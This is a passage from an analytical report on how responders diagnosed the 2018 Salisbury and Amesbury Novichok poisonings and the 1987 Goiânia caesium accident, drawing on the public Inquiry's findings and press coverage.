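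Lisa Wood, the paramedic treating Sergei, gave him naloxone, the opioid antidote. It had no detectable effect, which counts against opioids but does not rule them out. In the ambulance, a second paramedic, Karl Bulpitt, got ready to give him more. The BBC's *Spy's paramedic made 'excellent drug dosing error'* reports that Sergei vomited before the injection, and Bulpitt knocked over the drugs bag while hurrying to clear his airway. Bulpitt picked up what he thought were the naloxone vials and injected the contents. Sergei became slightly more responsive, which strengthened the suspicion of an overdose.

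Later that day Bulpitt went to restock the bag and found that no naloxone was missing. He had instead given atropine, which ambulances carry for patients with a slow heart rate. A doctor from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, identified by the Inquiry only as FT49, called this "an excellent drug dosing error" because it helped maintain Sergei's heart rate. Hughes was satisfied that it was an accident, and thought it could have done no harm and might have done some good.

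That is fair as far as treatment goes, but the mistake did make diagnosis harder. FT49 said it made a toxidrome "incredibly difficult" to recognise. Atropine suppresses some of the signs that distinguish a nerve agent from an opioid, such as heavy secretions. It may be one reason Sergei's lungs were clear, but it probably isn't the only one, because Yulia's were clear too and Hughes mentions no early atropine for her.

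The mistake also hid a clue. Sergei improved slightly after being given atropine, but the man who gave it thought he was seeing a response to naloxone. Had he known the drug was atropine, the improvement would have counted against an overdose. Gent and Winter later advised emergency departments that a good response to atropine is strong evidence of a nerve agent, though Sergei's slight response might not have persuaded anyone by itself.

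### The internet search and the seven signs

At Salisbury District Hospital both patients were in deep comas and could not breathe unaided. The staff put them in intensive care, with opioid poisoning as the working diagnosis.

Skripal lived in Salisbury under his own name. His driving licence was in his wallet, and his daughter was carrying a Russian mobile phone. That evening Wiltshire Police searched for his name online and found press reports of his work for Russian intelligence, his conviction and the prisoner exchange. Two detectives, Ben Mant and Nick Bailey, went to the hospital and spoke to Stephen Cockroft, the consultant treating the Skripals. Cockroft had already run a similar search and found the same reports. Mant was relieved that he didn't have to worry about sharing the information outside the police.

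The reports contained no toxicology, but they showed that deliberate poisoning was much more likely than it would be for almost anyone else found unconscious in a town centre. Within hours, the doctors and the police in Salisbury both had a reason to doubt the ordinary explanation. Litvinenko's doctors did not have this information at first, because he was in hospital under his new British name.

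The police learned less from official sources than from the search engine. Wiltshire Police had no record of Skripal. The duty officer at the regional counter-terrorism intelligence unit said that the unit had none either and told the police to treat the incident as routine. The duty officer had in fact found a note of a 2011 airport interview in which Skripal's son described his father as a retired Russian intelligence officer, but mentioned only the interview and not what the son had said. Hughes thought that a warning about Skripal's background should have been available to the local force, but found that its absence made little or no difference to the investigation because the police had already read the press reports.

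A police constable with CBRN training, whom the Inquiry called VN005, was the first to suspect the correct cause. He happened to be on duty, and his colleagues first consulted him because they thought a powerful opioid such as fentanyl might be involved. By the evening he had realised that this could be a CBRN attack, quite likely with an organophosphate, and he also considered radiation. He told Mant that the Skripals had seven of 12 signs of nerve agent poisoning.

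The seven matching signs out of 12 were weaker evidence than they may seem, because an overdose would probably also have produced some of them. Still, comparing the patients with a list led VN005 to the right family of poisons before there were any laboratory results.

His suspicion should have carried more weight. Detective Superintendent Tim Corner, the senior officer on call, telephoned scientific advisers several times that night. They largely discounted radiation, but they did not raise organophosphates or support VN005's idea. Mant was also reassured by the counter-terrorism unit's lack of interest in Skripal. Neither response was evidence against a nerve agent, and Hughes points out that the scientists had given Corner no reassurance on that question. As with the Geiger counter reading in Litvinenko's case, a negative answer about one kind of poison did not rule out the one actually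 used.

### The police at the front door

The police still did not know whether Skripal's house contained an unconscious person, a dangerous substance or evidence of what had happened. At about 2 a.m. on Monday they decided to go in, using a key from a neighbour. Three officers, including Bailey and VN005, put on protective suits, goggles, gloves, masks and overshoes, which VN005 had advised were suitable. A fourth officer, Oliver Bell, stayed outside on guard. The house was empty and the search team noticed nothing significant.

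Bailey had opened the front door, and when his goggles steamed up, he pushed them up with a gloved hand that had touched it. This probably brought the Novichok into contact with his face or the inside of the goggles. He became seriously ill over the next two days and then spent about 16 days in intensive care. He has made a substantial physical recovery, but Hughes thought it clear that he still has some after-effects.

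Bell never went inside, but he lent the search team his body-worn camera and torch and took both back when the team came out, which seems to have been enough to contaminate him. Within about 15 minutes of the team leaving, one of his eyes was twitching and painful, its pupil had shrunk to a pinpoint and his head felt fuzzy. He went to hospital that night. Staff decontaminated him and let him go home, but he had to return for tests on five later days. VN005 lost all feeling in one finger for several days.

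Bell, a guard, had one small, painful pupil, which was a significant clue. An opioid overdose normally narrows both pupils, and he had no reason to be suffering from one. The symptom suggested that something at the house was acting directly on his eye, as a nerve agent can.

Hughes was not satisfied that the officers would have taken greater precautions if their commanders had taken the nerve agent theory more seriously. The officers were already treating the house as a possible CBRN scene and had followed their own specialist's advice.

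The evidence supports him. VN005 already suspected an organophosphate, but he entered the house in the same equipment as the others and was probably contaminated too. Knowing the family of the poison did not protect VN005, because nobody knew it was on the door. Someone familiar with Novichoks could have warned the team that the poison stays on surfaces and spreads by touch, so they should not adjust their goggles or hand back a torch before cleaning it. But somebody would have had to guess the exact agent on the first night to give that warning. A strict general rule against touching the face or passing equipment out of a contaminated area would have given much the same protection, whatever the substance.

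### How the hospital reached a nerve agent diagnosis

On Monday both patients still had low blood pressure, a very low body temperature and no reflexes. James Haslam, an intensive care consultant, told the Inquiry that their symptoms were "too extreme" for an ordinary recreational overdose. According to the BBC, he began to suspect a nerve agent that day because he recognised the signs from studying for an exam years earlier.

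In Tokyo, Ishimatsu had recognised the effects of sarin because he had treated patients poisoned by pesticides, while Haslam seems to have relied on something he had read. This is encouraging because it means a doctor can recognise this kind of poisoning without having seen a case. But Haslam had also had a day to see that his two patients were not behaving like overdose cases, and by then his colleagues knew who Skripal was. It is hard to say how soon he would have thought of a nerve agent without those hints.

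Another member of the hospital's staff, the consultant microbiologist Paul Russell, had some CBRN training, although he was not in charge of either patient. His colleagues consulted him on Monday after the authorities declared a possible CBRN incident. He advised them on protective clothing and contacted the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, just outside Salisbury.

Porton Down contains the only British laboratory approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that oversees the treaty banning these weapons. Its experts worked closely with the doctors on the Skripals' treatment. They also identified the exact Novichok, and foreign laboratories later confirmed their finding for the OPCW. A hospital at the other end of the country could have telephoned the same experts, although its samples would have taken longer to arrive, so Porton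 Down's closeness to the attack was fortunate but may have mattered less than it seems.

The doctors arranged cholinesterase tests for both patients. By about 4 a.m. on Tuesday the results strongly suggested poisoning by an organophosphate or something similar. The police still did not know which chemical it was, who had used it or how it had reached the Skripals.

The BBC's *'Paramedics raised Novichok alarm but were overruled'* quotes an earlier report that the true cause emerged "15 hours later". That would be early on Monday morning, after VN005's first suspicion but almost a day before the test result, so the figure does not measure the time to either. It may refer to when the hospital and the police began to treat the case officially as a possible CBRN incident.

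The Skripals received atropine, pralidoxime and hyoscine, a drug related to atropine that acts more strongly on the brain. Hughes concluded that they would have died without the very high standard of care at Salisbury. Much of that care was general support that began before anyone had the right diagnosis. The wait for specific antidotes may have done some harm, particularly to Yulia, who was the sicker of the two and had not been given atropine by accident. But nobody can measure any such harm, and earlier pralidoxime might not have helped much, since oximes may work poorly against Novichoks.

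### What the doctors could look up about Novichoks

Novichoks were publicly known by 2018. Three Russian scientists, Vil Mirzayanov, Vladimir Uglev and Lev Fyodorov, had spoken publicly about the Soviet programme many years earlier, and researchers in several countries had since identified particular Novichoks. A doctor who looked them up could have learned that they were organophosphate nerve agents, which was enough to suggest a cholinesterase test and the standard antidotes.

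Experience of treating Novichok patients was much harder to find. Hughes knew of no other Novichok poisoning in Britain before or since the 2018 cases. The doctors therefore had little basis for predicting how quickly symptoms would appear after skin contact, how well the antidotes would work or how long the Skripals might stay in a coma. Yulia left hospital on 9 April, after five weeks, and Sergei on 16 May, after ten. Knowing the exact chemical structures would not have helped the doctors make these predictions. The specialists at Porton Down needed that sort of information to identify the agent, and they had it.

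### Twelve days to find the source

Knowing the agent's chemical family was much less useful to the people looking for the poison. Unlike sarin, this agent could still be on anything the Skripals had touched.

The Skripals could not help because they were unconscious. On 8 March doctors reduced Yulia's sedation to check her brain function, and she woke sooner than they expected. Cockroft tried to reassure her and asked whether someone had sprayed her. Her medical notes suggest that she agreed, but Cockroft recalled only that she had nodded or shaken her head from time to time. Hughes thought it was wrong to question a heavily sedated patient and gave no weight to her apparent answer, which would have led investigators to look for an attacker with a spray if they had believed it. When the police could interview her properly, she said she did not know how she had been poisoned.

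No one could work out where the Skripals had been poisoned from the time of their collapse alone, because the delay depends on how the poison entered the body. They became seriously ill a little over two hours after leaving the house, so the possible places included the house, the car, the pub, the restaurant and the streets between them.

Investigators had to test each location slowly to protect themselves and to avoid carrying traces between them. They found small amounts of the nerve agent in the pub and the restaurant, but not enough to explain two nearly fatal poisonings. Skripal's car had more, especially on the driver's door handle and the steering wheel. Investigators also spent a good deal of time on a car park ticket machine in case he had used a contaminated coin, but found nothing relevant.

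They began sampling the house on 9 March, after removing digital devices and other evidence. They found only low levels of contamination in the rooms, but more near the inside of the front door. On 16 March they sampled the outside of the door and found by far the highest contamination of the investigation, mostly around the handle. It had been there for 12 days in changeable weather, while forensic teams went in and out.

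The government had some secret information that might have pointed to the door, since it mentioned door handles as one of several possibilities. Hughes examined the material in closed hearings and concluded that it could not reasonably have led investigators to test the handle first. He added that finding the nerve agent there slightly earlier would have made no material difference to the investigation. This seems right for the days after the house was sealed off. All three officers who developed symptoms had gone to the house on the first night, within about 12 hours of the collapse, and nobody could have assembled and acted on such intelligence that quickly.

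### The washing advice of 11 March

The public also needed advice, because anyone who had been to the same pub or restaurant might have touched something contaminated. The police cordons could not protect people who had been there on Sunday before the Skripals fell ill. Sergei's hands were contaminated when he gave a boy a piece of bread by the river. The boy and two friends reportedly felt ill for a day or two, but tests several weeks later found no contamination. Hughes thought the boy may simply have been lucky.

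Public Health England, then the national public health agency, was responsible for most of the advice. It worked with the police, the hospital and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis. On 7 March, England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, and a senior police officer announced that the risk to the public was low. The scientists had concluded that people who had not become ill soon after indirect contact were unlikely to become seriously ill later.

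They were less sure about traces that people might touch again and again over weeks, for instance on clothes or at work. That risk depends on how long the specific agent lasts and what small amounts of it do to the body. SAGE and the health officials discussed whether people who had been to the affected places should do nothing unless they had symptoms, wash their clothes and wipe their belongings, or burn everything they had been carrying. The officials chose washing and wiping.

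Hughes says that officials made that choice in principle on 9 March and that it followed SAGE's advice. But he also reports that SAGE's meeting that day concluded that no further public advice was needed for the moment. Perhaps the officials settled on washing as a precaution after the scientists had judged the risk to be low. The officials spent the next two days preparing websites and helplines, and Davies announced the advice on the morning of Sunday 11 March, a week after the poisoning.

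Officials meant the announcement to be reassuring. Its figure of fewer than 500 people was their upper estimate of how many could have passed through the pub and the restaurant at the relevant times. Some of the public took it to mean that hundreds of people were in danger. Others asked why, if washing their clothes was worthwhile, they had been left wearing them for a week. Chris Whitty, who chaired SAGE at the time, later said that the advice "didn't land brilliantly well".

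According to a government review of the response, 11 March was the first date on which officials had the scientific basis and the arrangements to give the advice properly. That may be true of advice specific to this agent, but washing clothes and wiping a phone are easy precautions against almost any contamination, and officials could have suggested them on Monday or Tuesday while explaining that they did not yet know the risk. They worried that this would cause panic and overwhelm the hospital and the police with calls. Their worry was reasonable, since false reports were already circulating that the poison had affected 21 people.

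The delay seems to have damaged public confidence more than public health. On 13 March the government reported on its website that there had been no new cases since 4 March. People were still uneasy, partly because officials said it was safe to walk around the city, yet decontamination workers there wore full protective suits. Officials held several public meetings to calm the public.

Even an expert on Novichoks could make the response harder. Mirzayanov gave a television interview that week, and SAGE worried that viewers would think long-term exposure to small traces was more dangerous than its own scientists believed. SAGE discussed this on 16 March and left the advice unchanged. Officials had not yet warned people against picking up objects they found in the street.

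## The Amesbury poisonings, June 2018

On 30 June 2018 the nerve agent that had nearly killed the Skripals poisoned two more people in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, 44, died on 8 July. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, survived with lasting ill effects. Neither was a target. Hughes concluded that Skripal's attackers had thrown away a bottle of Novichok disguised as perfume, and that Rowley later found it and gave it to Sturgess.

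Hardly any of the responders had thought about nerve agents when the Skripals were attacked in March. By June they all knew about that attack, some had treated its victims, and the same hospital took in the new patients. Amesbury is therefore a test of how much better responders do once the knowledge exists. The paramedics who treated Rowley did far better than anyone had in March, but the police at the scene did not believe them.

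### Dawn Sturgess

Sturgess put the liquid on her wrists that Saturday morning in Rowley's flat. Rowley spilled some on his hands and washed it off. She collapsed within minutes, while he felt well enough to go out and fell ill only in the afternoon. According to ITV News' *Doctor was 'gobsmacked' when Yulia Skripal woke up*, FT49, the Porton Down doctor, explained that skin is thicker on the hands than on the wrists, that washing would have helped Rowley a great deal, and that Sturgess had probably breathed in some of the poison as she smelled it.

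Rowley called 999 at 10:14. He had found Sturgess in the bath with her clothes on, convulsing and foaming at the mouth. The first paramedic arrived about nine minutes later, and by then her heart had stopped. The crews gave her oxygen, adrenaline and, as a precaution, naloxone. They restarted her heart after it had been stopped for half an hour or more.

Accounts differ on what the crews thought was wrong. Wayne Darch, then head of emergency operations at the ambulance service, told the Inquiry that they thought they were dealing with an opioid overdose. But the BBC's reporter at the hearing understood that they suspected a cardiac arrest linked to a neurological problem. Keith Coomber, one of the paramedics, said he gave naloxone because it would help if she had taken opioids and do no harm if she hadn't. Either way, the crews saw no need for the auto-injector of nerve agent antidotes that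 their ambulances carried.

It would not have saved her. Hughes heard from a consultant paramedic, two intensive care specialists, the pathologist who examined her body and an expert on brain scans, and they agreed that she was beyond rescue before the first paramedic reached her. The nerve agent had stopped her breathing, so the oxygen in her blood ran down for several minutes before her heart stopped. This damages the brain more than a sudden cardiac arrest, when the blood is still full of oxygen. Hughes found that the ambulance crews and the hospital had given her appropriate care. Her family had asked the Inquiry to look into her treatment, and by the hearings they accepted that nothing could have saved her.

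### Charlie Rowley and the argument at the flat

After the ambulance left with Sturgess, Rowley collected his daily methadone from a pharmacy and went to a church fête with a friend, Sam Hobson. They were back at the flat by about 15:30. Rowley began sweating and behaving oddly, and at 18:42 Hobson called another ambulance.

Ben Channon and Lee Martin arrived five minutes later. Rowley was leaning against a wall, sweating, dribbling heavily and making noises like a cow. The paramedics first thought of an overdose, but the saliva and his tense muscles did not fit. They also knew that an ambulance had been to the same address earlier that day, so they were in effect dealing with two casualties. Both were based in Salisbury and knew the Skripal case well. They put on protective clothing before treating him, and Channon asked for the police, the fire brigade and a hazardous area response team.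 A third paramedic, Ian Parsons, who had been at the Skripal scene in March, soon arrived and suspected the same kind of poisoning.

Naloxone had no effect. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Paramedic recalls row with police over whether patient had Novichok poisoning*, Martin then said this was very similar to what they had learnt about after Salisbury. The crew gave Rowley atropine, with the auto-injector and into the bone marrow, and he dribbled less. Mark Faulkner, the consultant paramedic who advised the Inquiry, called the treatment exemplary and thought it might have been key to saving Rowley's life. In March, the Skripals' doctors had taken about a day to think of this family of poisons.

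The police, however, arrived at the flat believing this was a drugs case. Their control room had already concluded this from the police database, recent intelligence and some officers' knowledge of Rowley and Hobson. Acting Sergeant Iain McKerlie and Inspector Marcus Beresford-Smith crossed the cordon despite Parsons's warning and entered the flat with gloves but no other serious protection. They found needles and a sharps box, which seemed to confirm that drugs were the cause.

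Channon was frightened for them and asked why they were so certain. The conversation became heated, and one of the paramedics asked McKerlie what gave him the right to question their clinical judgement. McKerlie told the Inquiry that he had never questioned it. He still thought it was an overdose, but the paramedics' insistence gave him reservations, which he meant to raise with the inspector. Beresford-Smith decided that the police would treat it as an overdose, and he probably also sent the fire and ambulance crews away later. He apologised to the Inquiry for decisions that were "obviously wrong".

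Hughes accepted that the police had good grounds for suspecting drugs, since Rowley injected opioids and people used drugs in the flat. In March, a quick check on Skripal's background had helped because it revealed a reason someone might want to poison him. A similar check on Rowley suggested an ordinary explanation, and the police stopped looking for another. Heavy salivation and rigid muscles are not typical of an opioid overdose, although Hughes noted that one could have accounted for Rowley's symptoms. The only people there who were qualified to judge those signs were worried by them.

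Under the British emergency services' joint principles, commanders in such situations are supposed to meet in one place, share what they know and agree on the risk. Hughes found that this did not happen, because the police view overrode the others.

### How the police and the hospital reassured each other

Detective Sergeant Kerry Lawes went to Salisbury District Hospital to ask how the doctors were treating Sturgess. Stephen Jukes, the intensive care consultant in charge, thought opioids were the most likely cause of her illness. But he had helped treat the Skripals, and was slightly worried that she had been poisoned in the same way, or that someone had sold drugs contaminated with organophosphates.

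Lawes told Jukes that the police had recent intelligence about Rowley and drugs, which must have strengthened his provisional view. She then told McKerlie that the hospital was treating Sturgess as a probable overdose, and told the control room that the hospital was satisfied of this, although tests remained to be done. Neither message mentioned Jukes's worry. The officers at the flat had not told Lawes that the paramedics suspected a nerve agent, so she could not tell Jukes. The police and the hospital were each reassured by the other's opinion, but both opinions relied on the same information about Rowley.

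It also misled Paul Russell, the microbiologist with CBRN training who had contacted Porton Down in March. A colleague told him that both patients were known for drug and alcohol misuse. Russell knew that the paramedics suspected an organophosphate, but he did not ask them why, or what they had given Rowley. So he didn't know about the atropine, which could have hidden some of the signs he would have looked for. Late that evening he judged a chemical weapon highly unlikely and saw no need for decontamination at the hospital.

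Jukes acted on his doubts that same Saturday evening by messaging FT49 about two bedside devices that test for blocked cholinesterase. The hospital had received them in March, and he asked whether they were still available. On the Sunday he sent blood to a laboratory in Birmingham and told the police that organophosphates were possible. One of the devices was found, and it showed that Sturgess's cholinesterase was blocked. Jukes already had the experience, the contact and the test, whereas in March his colleague James Haslam had spent most of a night reading about organophosphates, according to BBC News' *Doctor 'gobsmacked' when spy's daughter woke up*.

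The doctors treated Rowley for blocked cholinesterase, and he went home on 20 July. Hughes found that the mistakes had not made either patient's injuries worse, although the failure to question the paramedics could have delayed Rowley's treatment.

The mistakes mattered more for other people's safety. When investigators searched the flat thoroughly, they found the bottle among the clutter on the kitchen worktop. Hughes wrote that the consequences could have been catastrophic if the two officers had touched it. On 2 July the police warned local drug users about a possible bad batch. The warning was reasonable given what Jukes had told them, but it would not have helped anyone who found a perfume bottle.

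Over those days some officers also described Sturgess as a well-known drug user. Everyone who knew her said she avoided drugs, and the force apologised to her family at the Inquiry.

### Who had received guidance since March

By the end of June, responders had received several documents about nerve agents, but none warned that a poisoned patient might look like someone who had taken an overdose.

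| Document | Who received it | Signs of nerve agent poisoning | Risk of confusion with opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature on the antidote auto-injector, 2017 | All staff of the regional ambulance service | Yes | No |
| Public Health England guidance, March 2018 | GPs and emergency departments, and all paramedics in Wiltshire | Yes | No |
| First note from the National CBRN Centre, March 2018 | CBRN advisers and commanders in the police, fire and ambulance services | Yes | No |
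| Second note from the National CBRN Centre, March 2018 | All first responders | Only general signs of hazardous substances | No |

An ordinary police officer would have seen only the last of these. The National CBRN Centre, part of counter-terrorism policing, restricted its note listing nerve agent signs because the incident was still sensitive at the time. Hughes thought this was understandable until the Prime Minister named the poison in Parliament on 12 March, after which its symptoms were no longer secret. Dominic Murphy, the counter-terrorism commander who led the investigation, agreed that the note could have gone to more people. Hughes found that police officers could and should have received advice on the risk of confusion.

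Wiltshire's deputy chief constable, Paul Mills, said he had understood Salisbury to be an isolated attack on one man. With hindsight, he thought the force should have reminded its staff what a second incident might look like. Darch said much the same about the ambulance service, which first warned its paramedics about the confusion in early July. Faulkner, however, did not criticise the omission and doubted that another document would help busy front-line crews much.

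The events at the flat partly support his view. Channon and Martin worked out from the signs, the earlier call and what they remembered of March that this was probably not an ordinary overdose, although none of their guidance mentioned opioids. Hughes thought the police had put their own intelligence first, even after the paramedics explained their concerns, rather than misread the symptoms. But he thought it "at least possible" that better guidance would have made the officers more open-minded. That seems about right, because a sergeant who had read that nerve agent poisoning can look like an overdose would at least have known that the needles did not rule out a nerve agent.

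An officer at the Department of Health and Social Care had seen the need in March. On 7 March the government asked for a paper on the worst that might reasonably happen next, and the officer finished it on 15 March. It set out three ways more nerve agent might come to light: a second targeted attack, discovery by an animal, or a person finding some that the attackers had discarded. It recommended spreading the lessons of Salisbury quickly to keep first responders safe and effective. But the covering email advised limited circulation, partly, it seems, for fear of alarming the public. Darch said he never saw the paper, and neither did the Public Health England official who was supposed to be working with its author.

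### Stephen Cockroft's account

Stephen Cockroft, who looked after the Skripals during their first 24 hours in hospital, told the Inquiry that the hospital had prevented him from sharing what he had learned. *Salisbury Consultant 'removed from treating Yulia Skripal after asking her what happened'* (O'Reilly, 2024) reports that the hospital took him off Yulia Skripal's treatment after he questioned her when she woke. According to ITV News, the hospital suspended him from the intensive care unit and told him that discussing the poisonings again would count as "serious misconduct". He said this kept him from speaking at two debriefings with other clinicians, the second shortly before Sturgess collapsed. He called it a lost opportunity to describe what he had seen in the first few hours and how he had recognised a poisoning.

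It is hard to say how much Cockroft's colleagues missed by not hearing from him. He had not recognised a nerve agent either. He told the Inquiry that it would have been "a pretty wild thing" to think of in Salisbury that night, and that he had considered carfentanil, a very strong opioid. Jukes, the doctor in charge of Sturgess, had treated the Skripals too, so he did not depend on a debriefing. Still, if an experienced consultant like Cockroft had explained how nerve agent poisoning was mistaken for opioid poisoning in the first hours, the hospital would have had a warning that the written guidance left out. It might have prompted Russell to ask the paramedics a few more questions. Even if Cockroft was wrong to question Yulia Skripal, that was no reason to stop him from describing her symptoms to other doctors.

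### The decision not to warn people about discarded objects

After the Amesbury poisonings, officials told the public not to pick up anything they had not dropped themselves. Sturgess's family argued that officials should have given this simple advice in March.

Officials had considered that the attackers might have discarded some Novichok. Public Health England's response group noted on 9 March that it was moving towards telling people not to pick up unidentified containers. The police searched the hedges, scrubland and playground near Skripal's house in case the attackers had left something behind. Sally Davies, the chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that the thought of discarded Novichok had given her nightmares. In June, before Sturgess fell ill, a health department official told a government reviewer that colleagues had considered that a bottle might have been discarded. They had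 agreed to be ready to treat more patients "but not to stoke panic", because they assumed the assassin had acted professionally.

Nobody recorded a decision, which later caused confusion. When Davies gave the advice in July, she believed she was repeating what she had said in March. The Home Secretary told Parliament that she had already given the advice in March, and Public Health England told the World Health Organization the same. Hughes found that they were all mistaken. He thought it most likely that officials had considered the warning and decided against it, and he criticised them for not recording this.

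He did not criticise the decision itself. Such a warning implies that a deadly poison might be on any surface and that people cannot avoid it however careful they are. The attackers might have dropped it anywhere they had been, so he thought the warning would have had to cover the railway line to London, much of the capital and the area around the airports. Like the washing advice, it risked prompting a flood of worried calls. It also seemed unlikely that trained agents would leave the poison where a passer-by might find it.

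These are serious reasons, but two are weaker than they look. Officials could have started with Salisbury alone, just as they had given the washing advice only to people who had been to certain places. By mid-March they also knew that the attackers had put the poison on a front door, where a neighbour or a postman could have touched it, which was some evidence that the attackers did not care whom else they hurt. Fear of alarming the public cannot explain why most police officers had no list of symptoms. If the plan was to cope with new patients as they appeared, the people likely to reach them first needed to know the symptoms.

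An earlier warning might well not have saved Sturgess, though Hughes said that it was impossible to know. He thought that Rowley had probably found the bottle within a few days of 4 March, before officials could have issued a warning. Rowley often picked up things that other people had thrown away, and when police stopped him at a cordon in the city centre late on 11 March, the day of the washing advice, he said he was checking the bins for things to sell. A warning would have protected Sturgess only if it had made him think again about something he already owned, or made her suspicious of a boxed perfume from her partner more than three months later.

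### What the police kept from health officials

Counter-terrorism police did not tell Public Health England what they knew about the two suspects' routes through Salisbury, or that the men's London hotel room was contaminated. Nicholas Gent, then the agency's senior medical adviser, said the police had never asked for his advice on the covert investigation. This is The Coast, a local radio station's website, reports that the family's barrister, Michael Mansfield, cited documents in which health bodies complained that secrecy and centralised decisions had hampered the response.

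SAGE, the scientific advisory group, met on 10 July to consider the information. There were gaps in the camera footage of the two men, so any remaining Novichok could have been anywhere in a large area, or out of the country. Hughes concluded that sharing the routes in the spring would not have shown health officials where to look, although it might have given them one more reason to issue the warning. He also accepted the case for secrecy. A hostile state would have wanted to know what the police had found, and information is difficult to control once even a few more people have it. The argument for secrecy applies to the suspects' movements, but not to the symptoms of a poison that the government had already named.

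Mansfield said the poisonings resulted from an "abject failure" to protect the public (Rigley, 2024, *Salisbury Novichok poisonings due to 'abject Government failure to protect public'*). He also blamed a mindset after March that something so rare would not happen again. Mills's evidence gives this some support, because he said he had thought the attack was a one-off.

When Hughes published his findings in December 2025, the family responded through their solicitors in Birnberg Peirce's *Statement on behalf of Dawn Sturgess' family* (2025). They correctly said that the Inquiry had vindicated Sturgess and found shortcomings in the guidance for emergency crews. They also said it had found that officials never properly considered the warning about discarded objects. That goes further than Hughes, who thought officials probably had considered it and faulted them for keeping no record.

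The family were also concerned that Hughes made no recommendations. He wrote that the services had already fixed the gaps in their guidance. Bevan Brittan (2025), the law firm that represented the ambulance service, says first responders' training now covers the risk of mistaking nerve agent poisoning for an overdose.

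## Two contrasting cases: Goiânia in 1987 and the Moscow theatre in 2002

In Japan, the United States and Britain, specialists were willing to help responders and near enough to do so within days. Goiânia, in central Brazil, however, is more than 900 kilometres from the country's main radiation protection centres. In Moscow, the security service knew what had poisoned hundreds of hostages but did not tell the doctors treating them.

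### Goiânia: two weeks of wrong diagnoses

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia moved and left behind a treatment machine containing radioactive caesium-137. The clinic's licence required it to notify CNEN, Brazil's nuclear energy commission, but CNEN never received proper notice. Most of the building was demolished, and the treatment rooms stood derelict. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reconstructs what happened next from interviews with the people involved.

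By 13 September 1987, two men looking for scrap had taken the part that held the caesium to one of their homes. Both vomited that day and blamed something they had eaten. On 14 September one of them had diarrhoea, dizziness and a swollen hand. He sought medical help the next day, was told he had an allergic reaction to bad food, and stayed at home for a week.

The other man kept working on the part and broke the seal on the caesium. On 18 September he sold the pieces to a junkyard manager, who noticed that night that the material glowed blue. The manager thought it might be valuable, or even supernatural, and took it indoors. Over the next few days friends and relatives came to look at it. Some took fragments home, and several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter.

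The manager's wife began vomiting, and a hospital examined her sometime between 21 and 23 September. The doctors also diagnosed a food allergy and sent her home. The first patient entered another hospital on 23 September with radiation burns. Doctors there mistook them for a symptom of a disease and transferred him to the city's Tropical Diseases Hospital on 27 September.

Doctors diagnosed other patients with food poisoning, contact dermatitis or pemphigus, a blistering skin disease fairly common in central Brazil. As with opioids in Salisbury, they chose an explanation that was common locally. The IAEA found that doctors had made similar mistakes in earlier radiation accidents, diagnosing insect, spider and snake bites, viral infections and chemical exposure.

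### A bag on the bus and a borrowed detector

By 28 September, so many people around the junkyard manager's wife were ill that she became convinced the glowing powder was the cause. Her husband had sold the remnants to another junkyard, so she went there with one of his employees, had him put them in a bag and took it by bus to the city's public health department. She told a doctor there that it was "killing her family". He left the bag on his desk for some time, then grew worried and moved it to a chair in the courtyard.

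Meanwhile, a doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital had begun to suspect that radiation had caused his patients' skin lesions. He contacted a colleague who also ran the local toxicological information centre. The doctor who had the bag thought it contained pieces of X-ray equipment and had separately contacted the same man, so one person now knew about both the lesions and the bag. An official they consulted suggested asking a medical physicist, and knew one who happened to be visiting Goiânia.

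On the morning of 29 September the physicist borrowed a scintillometer, a sensitive radiation detector, from a government agency that used it to prospect for uranium. While he was still some distance from the health department, the needle went to the top of the scale whichever way he pointed it. He assumed the instrument was broken and went back for another. Caesium-137, unlike polonium, gives off plenty of penetrating gamma rays, and the second detector convinced him that a powerful source was nearby. He arrived at 10:20, just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the bag into a river. The caesium was in a highly soluble form, so the river would have carried it further.

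State officials found his account hard to believe, and he had to persist before they let him see the health secretary. Someone finally reached CNEN's emergency coordinator by telephone at 3 p.m. The coordinator called the physicist and the physician named on the old clinic's licence, and they tentatively identified the source. The coordinator landed in Goiânia at 12:30 the next morning.

### Which fact would have shortened the delay

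Goiânia's distance from the experts delayed their arrival by less than ten hours, but 13 days passed between the first medical consultation and the first correct suspicion of radiation.

The most useful fact the doctors lacked was where the metal had come from. The two men knew they had taken it from a disused clinic, though not what it was. A doctor could have guessed what a radiotherapy machine might contain, but the IAEA's chronology mentions no doctor who heard about the machine before 28 September. Vomiting and diarrhoea alone would not suggest radiation, but in a man with one swollen hand who had just spent days taking apart a radiotherapy machine, they would have been a good reason to call a physicist.

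Better training in radiation injuries would have helped too, especially once the burns appeared. The IAEA recommended wider education and marking radioactive sources with warnings the public would recognise. But the clinic could have prevented the accident by telling CNEN about the machine in 1985.

In Goiânia, the information existed but had not reached the doctors, though nobody had tried to keep it secret from them. The clinic's former staff knew about the source and CNEN had licensed it, and they identified it the same day somebody asked them.

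### What the delay cost in Goiânia

The manager's wife, two of his employees and his six-year-old niece died within four weeks of entering hospital. None of them had any known contact with the caesium before 18 September, when the pieces reached the junkyard. A correct diagnosis on 15 September could therefore have saved all four.

A correct diagnosis when the manager's wife first went to hospital might have saved some of those who died. The two employees were exposed mostly while working on the pieces between 22 and 24 September. The girl handled fragments during a meal on 24 September, after her father had brought them home. Goiânia is therefore much stronger evidence that a late diagnosis can cause harm than Litvinenko's case, because he had swallowed a fatal amount before he saw any doctor.

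The delay also gave the contamination time to spread. Heavy rain between 21 and 28 September carried some of the caesium further into the environment. Specialists checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. Most of those checked came on their own initiative because they were afraid. Workers demolished seven houses, and the clean-up produced about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste. The International Radiation Protection Association, in *Goiania's Legacy*, gives a figure of 3,000 cubic metres and says the waste must stay isolated for 300 years.

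The specialists' distance from Goiânia affected treatment more than diagnosis. No medical staff at the Goiânia General Hospital were trained to handle contaminated patients, and the IAEA says that the 11 most seriously affected patients were left unattended until specialists arrived. A strike made the situation worse. One doctor on the specialist team had completed three months' training in radiation accidents only months earlier.

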